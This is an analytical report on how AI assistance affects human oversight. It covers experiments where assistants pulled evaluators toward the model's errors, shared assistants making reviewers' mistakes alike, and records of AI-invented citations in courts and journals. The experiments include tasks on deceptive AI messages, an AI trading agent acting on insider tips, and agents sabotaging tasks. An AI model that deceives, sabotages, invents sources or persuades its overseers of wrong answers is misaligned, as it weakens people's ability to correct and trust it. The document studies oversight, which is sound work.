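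Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this. The change is clearer in a signal detection analysis that counts a committee's wrong answer as agreement with the model's mistake. With candidate answers, the committees' sensitivity to Sonnet's errors fell from about 0.4 to 0.2. With subtasks, their sensitivity to Gemini's errors stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, but they agreed with the model more often. These figures are rough because they combine very different tasks. Sensitivity was low even without assistance, so these people would have been poor overseers anyway.

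Offering people alternative answers did not protect them from the assistant's mistakes. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a task about deceptive AI messages, and 16% of the time in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. Nobody saw Sonnet's ranking or confidence, which suggests that its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing.

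In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. All three people who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers called it deceptive, but were less confident on average than the unassisted group. They seem to have given up a correct judgement without being sure of the new one.

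The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show random assignment. In a task about household robots, 11 people made all the unassisted judgements, while 43 people worked with subtasks. Some differences may therefore reflect who took part. However, the drop in corrections appeared with both kinds of assistance. Jain's fact-checking experiments, which used a separate group for each kind of assistance, also found that people did worse when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning.

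### Results by type of task

The effect of assistance varied greatly from task to task. These are the percentages of right answers on the test questions in Shi and colleagues' study:

| Task | People alone | With candidate answers | With subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about cultures | 71 | 72 | 73 | 73 | 67 |
| Which reply a user preferred | 46 | 50 | 45 | 53 | 49 |
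| Whether a robot should refuse a task | 85 | 83 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| Whether an AI message is deceptive | 47 | 42 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40 | 42 | 48 | 49 | 47 |
| Facts that need a web search | 80 | 53 | 77 | 81 | 89 |
| When to treat groups differently | 38 | 69 | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| Whether an AI agent is sabotaging its task | 61 | 66 | 72 | 69 | 72 |

The largest gain came on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently, where both models knew far more than the people did. The largest loss came on facts that need a web search. The models could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting people, and the scores of people who followed Sonnet's suggestions fell from 80% to 53%. In both cases, assistance seems to have moved people towards what the assistant knew.

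If that happens generally, an assistant will help evaluators in fields where it is strong and hurt them where it is weak. The same assistant could improve oversight at a hospital and worsen it at a law firm. Oversight would then last longest where the assistant is strong, which may not be where the evaluators know most.

In the robot task, committees accepted unsafe plans more often with assistance, a dangerous change that the table does not show. Unassisted committees wrongly accepted 10.3% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 18.8% for committees given candidate answers and 15.1% for those given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans improved.

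### Critics and split work

An AI critic points out possible faults in a piece of work and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. In principle, this reduces the demand on the reviewer's attention in any field. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty pages and 5% of sound ones. In a 1,000-page file with ten faulty pages, it flags nine of the faulty pages and about 50 sound ones. The reviewer reads about 59 pages instead of 1,000, and about 15% of them are faulty instead of 1%. Because faults are less rare among the pages she reads, she should also be less likely to miss them. But she needs to know the field to tell the nine real faults from the 50 false alarms, and nobody is likely to find the fault on the page that the critic did not flag.

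The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. Jain and colleagues report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off in which a critic that finds more real bugs also reports more imaginary ones. They think a team of people and AI may be harder to fool than either alone, because their weaknesses differ.

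Splitting work into parts also eases limits on memory and time, and a 2021 project that summarised books piece by piece was an early success. But few experiments have tested this approach with people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the two together did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of them alone, although the difference could be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work also did better, but the comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

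Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answer most of them itself, while people handled those on which its confidence was low. Accuracy was higher than that of unassisted people by 25 points on questions about long texts, 10 points on facts that need a web search, and 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions. It did not change on any of the three deception tests, and it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The test covered only 122 questions across eight datasets, so individual figures could easily change in a larger study.

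The committees may have failed on deception because the model, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, created subtasks about gardening advice, and nobody was assigned to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having their assistant explain how each subtask related to the overall question. The committees then matched Gemini's own score on the sabotage task, but gained only about one point on the deceptive messages.

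Splitting a document can also hide errors that involve more than one part, such as conflicting clauses in a contract. Splitting should therefore help most in fields where documents have independent parts, such as lists of factual claims.

Giving evaluators more to read can also use up the time an assistant was supposed to save. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent on a question did not consistently make them more accurate. On the cultural questions, the assistant had already filled in every subtask in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

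### A shared assistant as a common cause

Assistance has so far helped most clearly in tasks where an evaluator can inspect evidence or narrow down a long text, so it is unlikely to postpone oversight failure equally in every field. Like debate, it should help most in fields where errors leave checkable traces, which are often the fields where checking is already easiest. By itself, that would spread the failures further apart in time.

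Shi and colleagues measured how much two judges' mistakes overlap, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The overlap was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, even though different companies built the two models. Because people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's, a less accurate human committee was often a more useful check on a model than a second model was. Human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

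Assistance seems to remove much of that advantage. The published rates imply that the overlap between people's mistakes and Sonnet's rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 when people saw its candidate answers, and that the overlap with Gemini's mistakes rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 when people used its subtasks. With an assistant, people's mistakes were as similar to the model's as another AI model's mistakes were.

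This weakens safeguards that depend on several people checking the same work. Suppose that a company, a journal and a regulator each review a drug study. If each catches 36.7% of the errors, as unassisted committees did with Sonnet's mistakes, and their misses are unrelated, about 25% of the errors get past all three. If each catches only 20.6%, about 50% do. The share would probably be higher if all three used the same assistant, because it would steer them towards the same mistakes.

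The same could happen across fields if a few companies supply the assistants that lawyers, doctors and programmers use. A new version that gave more convincing arguments for its wrong answers would reach all of them within weeks, so its release would determine when this common-cause failure occurred. But none of these trials measured which assistants different professions use, so extending their results to whole professions is an inference.

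A shared assistant carries dangers, but its faults can also be corrected quickly. If one hospital discovers that the assistant misreads dosage tables, the supplier can fix the fault for every hospital at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of evaluators. Someone has to notice the fault first, though, and the people best placed to do so are those whose judgement the assistant has not influenced.

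People with AI assistance don't always make the same mistake. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three people answering saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each gave a different wrong answer. Comparing their answers would have exposed the problem, but not if all three had copied the same wrong answer.

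The trials suggest two ways to keep evaluators' judgements independent. One is to show them the assistant's evidence without its verdict, as in the fact-checking experiment. This works only where there is evidence to show, and only for evaluators who know enough to interpret it. The other, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing, is to have evaluators record their own answer before they see the assistant's. But forming an independent answer takes about as long as working without assistance, so this loses most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. An organisation could ask for independent answers on only a random tenth of the work. That would take far less time and show whether assisted evaluators were catching fewer errors, though the assistant could still influence judgements on the rest.

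## The record of human review in courts, journals, software and medicine

Trials of assisted review show how people check AI work when researchers are watching. Lawyers, journal reviewers, programmers and doctors now check AI work as part of their jobs, and their mistakes have left a record. This record is less complete than the experimental evidence, because most fields notice only some of their errors. But it can help to show who was checking, what they missed, when the errors began to multiply, and whether the reviewers lacked time, attention or knowledge.

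### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent sources. A lawyer who asks for precedents may get a case that no court decided, with a plausible name, date and page number. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over such citations.

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,398 cases in May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 by October, 1,264 of them from 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October.

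Invented citations are useful evidence about why human review fails because they are easy to catch. Gaube and colleagues write that catching AI errors depends partly on how detectable they are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. Checking whether a case exists takes very little ability, since anyone can search for it in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions. A trained lawyer who files a brief citing an imaginary case had the legal knowledge to check it, so she probably lacked the time, the attention or the will.

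Lawyers who fail to check their citations often blame a lack of time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists American cases in which lawyers gave this reason. Lawyers facing a penalty have an interest in sounding overworked, though, and some give other excuses. One in New York blamed viruses and malware on his computer. Inexperience is a poor explanation in at least some cases. In June 2026, South Korea's Intellectual Property Court found that all eight precedents in one filing did not exist. The lawyer had 27 years of experience, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*.

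Some people don't check because they don't know that AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues say this is often true of people who represent themselves in court. One warning would teach them this, and the lesson applies in every field. Others may come across AI output without seeking it. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search.

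People easily fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, when most of the machine's citations are real. Liu and colleagues had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of them, the best model of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. If a lawyer files a brief with ten unchecked citations, and each carries the same independent risk, the brief has about a 12% chance of containing at least one invented case with the 2024 model and a 49% chance with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

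When lawyers skip this work, it falls to clerks, judges and the lawyers' opponents. One Korean judge told the newspaper that judges used to trust briefs but now have to check first whether the precedents are real. Some invented authorities get past judges and arbitrators too. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Reviewing courts caught both of these errors, but the number that no one caught is unknown.

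Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 cases, someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. To catch this, a checker has to read and understand the ruling, not just look it up, so a miss could reflect a lack of time or a lack of knowledge. Such errors are also easier to overlook than invented authorities, and the database probably undercounts them more.

Checking software could make the remaining errors harder to interpret. The best automated checker that Liu and colleagues tested reliably detected nonexistent cases but had more trouble with wrong page references and misdescribed rulings. It found 84.4% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were mistaken. Courts that adopt such tools will remove many of the errors that anyone could have found, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only a lawyer would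 notice.

### Invented references in research papers

Authors, preprint moderators, reviewers and editors all have a chance to notice an invented reference before a journal publishes it. To find out how many they miss, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Typing errors and obscure sources also cause references to fail to match, so they counted only unmatched references above the rate before language models came into wide use. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

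Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes at length. One in 2,828 papers contained at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits differ greatly on how common invented references are. Both covered open-access papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there in August 2025 were invented, while the figures from Topaz's team work out at about 0.013% for the last quarter of that year, about twenty times lower. One likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which invented references are less likely to have. The team also could not estimate how many invented references it missed or, as Practical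 Neurology notes, distinguish careless use of AI from deliberate fraud. But each team applied one method to every year, so a change in methods can't explain the increase that both found.

Moderators and journals caught few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server. Manuscripts that the moderators rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, so approval was still some evidence that a manuscript's references were real, even though moderators don't set out to check them. When the researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

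Expert reviewers in AI research have missed invented citations, though few people know more about the failings of language models. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 such citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In 2026, final checks at ACL, a conference on language processing, found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

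Reviewers probably should not have spent their time looking up references. The 53 NeurIPS papers with invented references were among 4,841 that a detection company scanned, or about one in 91. If a typical paper has 50 references and each takes a minute to look up, a reviewer would need 76 hours on average to find one affected paper. Software can do most of that search. An invented reference shows that nobody looked it up, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewers judged the paper's argument.

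Last authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors of comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature less well find it harder to spot a fake reference. However, less experienced authors may also rely on AI more, which could help explain the difference.

### Journals under strain

Review has held up better at *Organization Science*, a management journal, but it has taken more people. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis by the journal's editors of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. The editors used a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, which is unreliable for a single paper but can show trends. The journal invited authors to revise and resubmit 11.9% of papers with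 little or no AI writing, compared with 3.2% of papers with the most. Published articles remained overwhelmingly human-written, as far as the program could tell.

This suggests that the editors could still tell weak papers from strong ones, although there was no independent measure of quality to confirm it. Much of the AI writing probably came from older models, whose prose is easier to recognise.

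The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. The number of editors grew faster than submissions, so each submission may now take more of an editor's effort, perhaps because reviewers help less than they did. More than 30% of reviews show signs of AI use. Human-written reviews correlated with editors' decisions, but AI-heavy ones did not.

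Hiring can work for a journal because its load grows fairly slowly. A rise of 42% in a little over three years is about 12% a year. At that rate, doubling the staff would cover about six years of growth, provided that the work per submission stops growing. In software, where some measures of the load double in months, doubling the staff would cover less than a year.

Journals may also be able to get good reviews from AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers. The expert reviews came from a Harvard service that pays reviewers well to read each paper in full and suggest improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the experts' guidelines and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 judged which review was better, and former journal editors judged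 a sample. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the experts' rate.

These experts had specialised knowledge and good reasons to be careful, so if the result holds, people can be worse reviewers than AI even under favourable conditions. The result concerns the quality of the comments, and the researchers did not test whether following them led to better papers. Because AI judges may prefer AI prose, the researchers also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

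Comparisons of human and AI peer review have had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The quality of the model and the care taken in using it may explain why AI reviews did so well at Harvard while AI-heavy reviews at *Organization Science* gave editors so little information. A journal that relied on AI reviews would need fewer hours from its experts, but if many journals used the same model, they would all share its blind spots.

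### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it goes in. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports a July 2026 study of one mid-sized company by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers. As AI pull requests increased, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from around 19% to around 84%.

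The share of changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled, from 11% to 32%. Here people stopped reviewing changes more than they approved bad ones, which fits the view that oversight ends when nobody will pay for it. But the news report doesn't include the number of defects. If the unreviewed changes were mostly trivial, the company may have been rationing its reviewers' time sensibly.

### Skill loss among clinicians

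Medical errors are harder to confirm than invented citations. When a doctor accepts a wrong reading of a scan, there is no archive where anyone can look up the right one, and the patient may not fall ill for years. In trials of physicians with faulty AI advice, researchers had to introduce the errors themselves. Hospitals can, however, measure how well doctors work without AI once they have become used to it.

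The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists at several centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

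Critics have published several objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study included only 19 endoscopists and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the inspection. Two other measures, the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although they should have if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on it.

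A parallel in aviation is better established. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The weakened skills are the ones an overseer of AI needs most.

Two analyses together covering 133 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, which gives reason for optimism about AI. Margondai and colleagues note that generative AI, unlike a calculator, takes over some of the composition of thought, and they hypothesize that this makes it more harmful. A study by Liu, Christian and colleagues, quoted in misaligned bits' *Retracted*, found that AI assistance improved people's performance at first, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. If people lose persistence as well as knowledge,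 their checking would suffer in every field.

If specialists lose knowledge, the dates when oversight fails in different fields could move closer together. In the additive model of checking skill, field A had 10 points of knowledge and its oversight lasted 24 months, while field C had 25 points and its oversight lasted 44 months. If specialists in both fields lost half of their knowledge, oversight would last 19 months in field A and 31.5 in field C. The gap would shrink from 20 months to 12.5 because field C would lose more points of knowledge.

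This requires both fields to lose skill at about the same time, and they may not. People rely on AI most where it is strongest, which in the model is field A, where oversight is already closest to failing. If only field A lost half of its knowledge, the gap between the fields would widen to 25 months. Skill loss might therefore widen the gap at first, and narrow it only once AI was good enough for the best-informed specialists to rely on it too.

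### Does the timing fit a broad wave?

| Field | Who checks | What got through | When it rose | What evaluators probably lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Lawyers, then opponents, clerks and judges | Invented and misdescribed cases | From 2023, steeply in 2025 | Time or attention; perhaps knowledge for misdescribed cases |
| Research papers | Authors, moderators, reviewers and editors | Invented references | From 2023, most steeply from mid-2024 | Time or attention; often nobody had the job of checking |
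| Software (one company) | Other programmers | Changes that no person reviewed | By mid-2026 | Time |
| Medicine (colonoscopy) | The doctor | Possibly missed growths | After AI became routine | Possibly skill |

Invented citations spread through courts and research papers within about two years of each other, among people with very different training. This pattern is consistent with a broad failure caused by shared limits, but also with several other explanations.

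The simplest alternative explanation is that people in many fields adopted the same tools at the same time. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in subfields of arXiv where more authors seemed to write with AI. The correlation was 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained. They suggest the steep rise in invented references from mid-2024 may reflect AI products that could search the web and gather citations automatically.

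A broad wave of oversight failures would happen partly through adoption, since the argument for one requires the volume of AI work to rise in many fields together. But adoption could also multiply errors without any change in how well people check. Suppose that moderators miss 79% of invented references. If authors submit 1,000 of them one year and 10,000 the next, the number that gets through rises from 790 to 7,900, even though the moderators are as good as before. The court database and the audits of papers count errors, so we can't tell from them whether evaluators now miss a larger share. Invented references were too rare before 2023 to say how well people would have caught them then.

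Better reporting could also explain part of the rise in the courts. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that of the 712 decisions then in Charlotin's database, judges wrote about 90% in 2025. By then they knew what to look for. Liu and colleagues' checker found several citation errors that had escaped notice in briefs filed before language models arrived. Nobody seems to have run one checker over random samples of court filings from each year, as Zhao's and Topaz's teams did for papers. Those teams' audits make a real increase in the courts likely, but not necessarily one as large as the fifteenfold jump in American lawyers' cases between 2024 and 2025. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls even the higher totals "just a drop in the ocean" of litigation, although nobody knows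 how many invented citations courts miss.

Weak incentives are another possible cause. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and the median dollar figure, where one is given, is $3,000. At *Organization Science*, the business schools that had responded most to a ranking based on publication counts also increased their submissions after ChatGPT's release, mostly with papers that contained AI writing. These incentives are older than ChatGPT, so they can't explain when the errors began, but they may explain why people didn't check more when AI gave them more to check. The filer saves an hour, and the opponent, the clerk or the journal's readers have to deal with the errors. If weak incentives are the main cause, larger penalties and automatic reference checks could fix much of the problem without increasing anyone's capacity for attention.

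The failures also came from AI's tendency to invent citations. People missed the invented citations because they didn't check them, and a model that stopped inventing them would end the problem even if its users were just as careless. The record therefore shows that people under pressure skip even a check that takes a minute, but it can't show how long evaluators will keep catching errors as AI systems improve and their errors become subtler.

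Finally, the record covers mainly the errors that are easiest to confirm. Zhao and colleagues chose citations because a reference either exists or doesn't, and courts can establish that a case is imaginary far more conclusively than anyone can establish that a business strategy was bad. Reviewers miss errors of this kind when they run out of time, attention or willingness to check, so a record made up of them will tend to point towards shared limits. When an evaluator approves a flawed argument because she doesn't know enough, the mistake is much less likely to be recorded. Oversight could be failing separately in each field for this reason without the failures appearing in any database.
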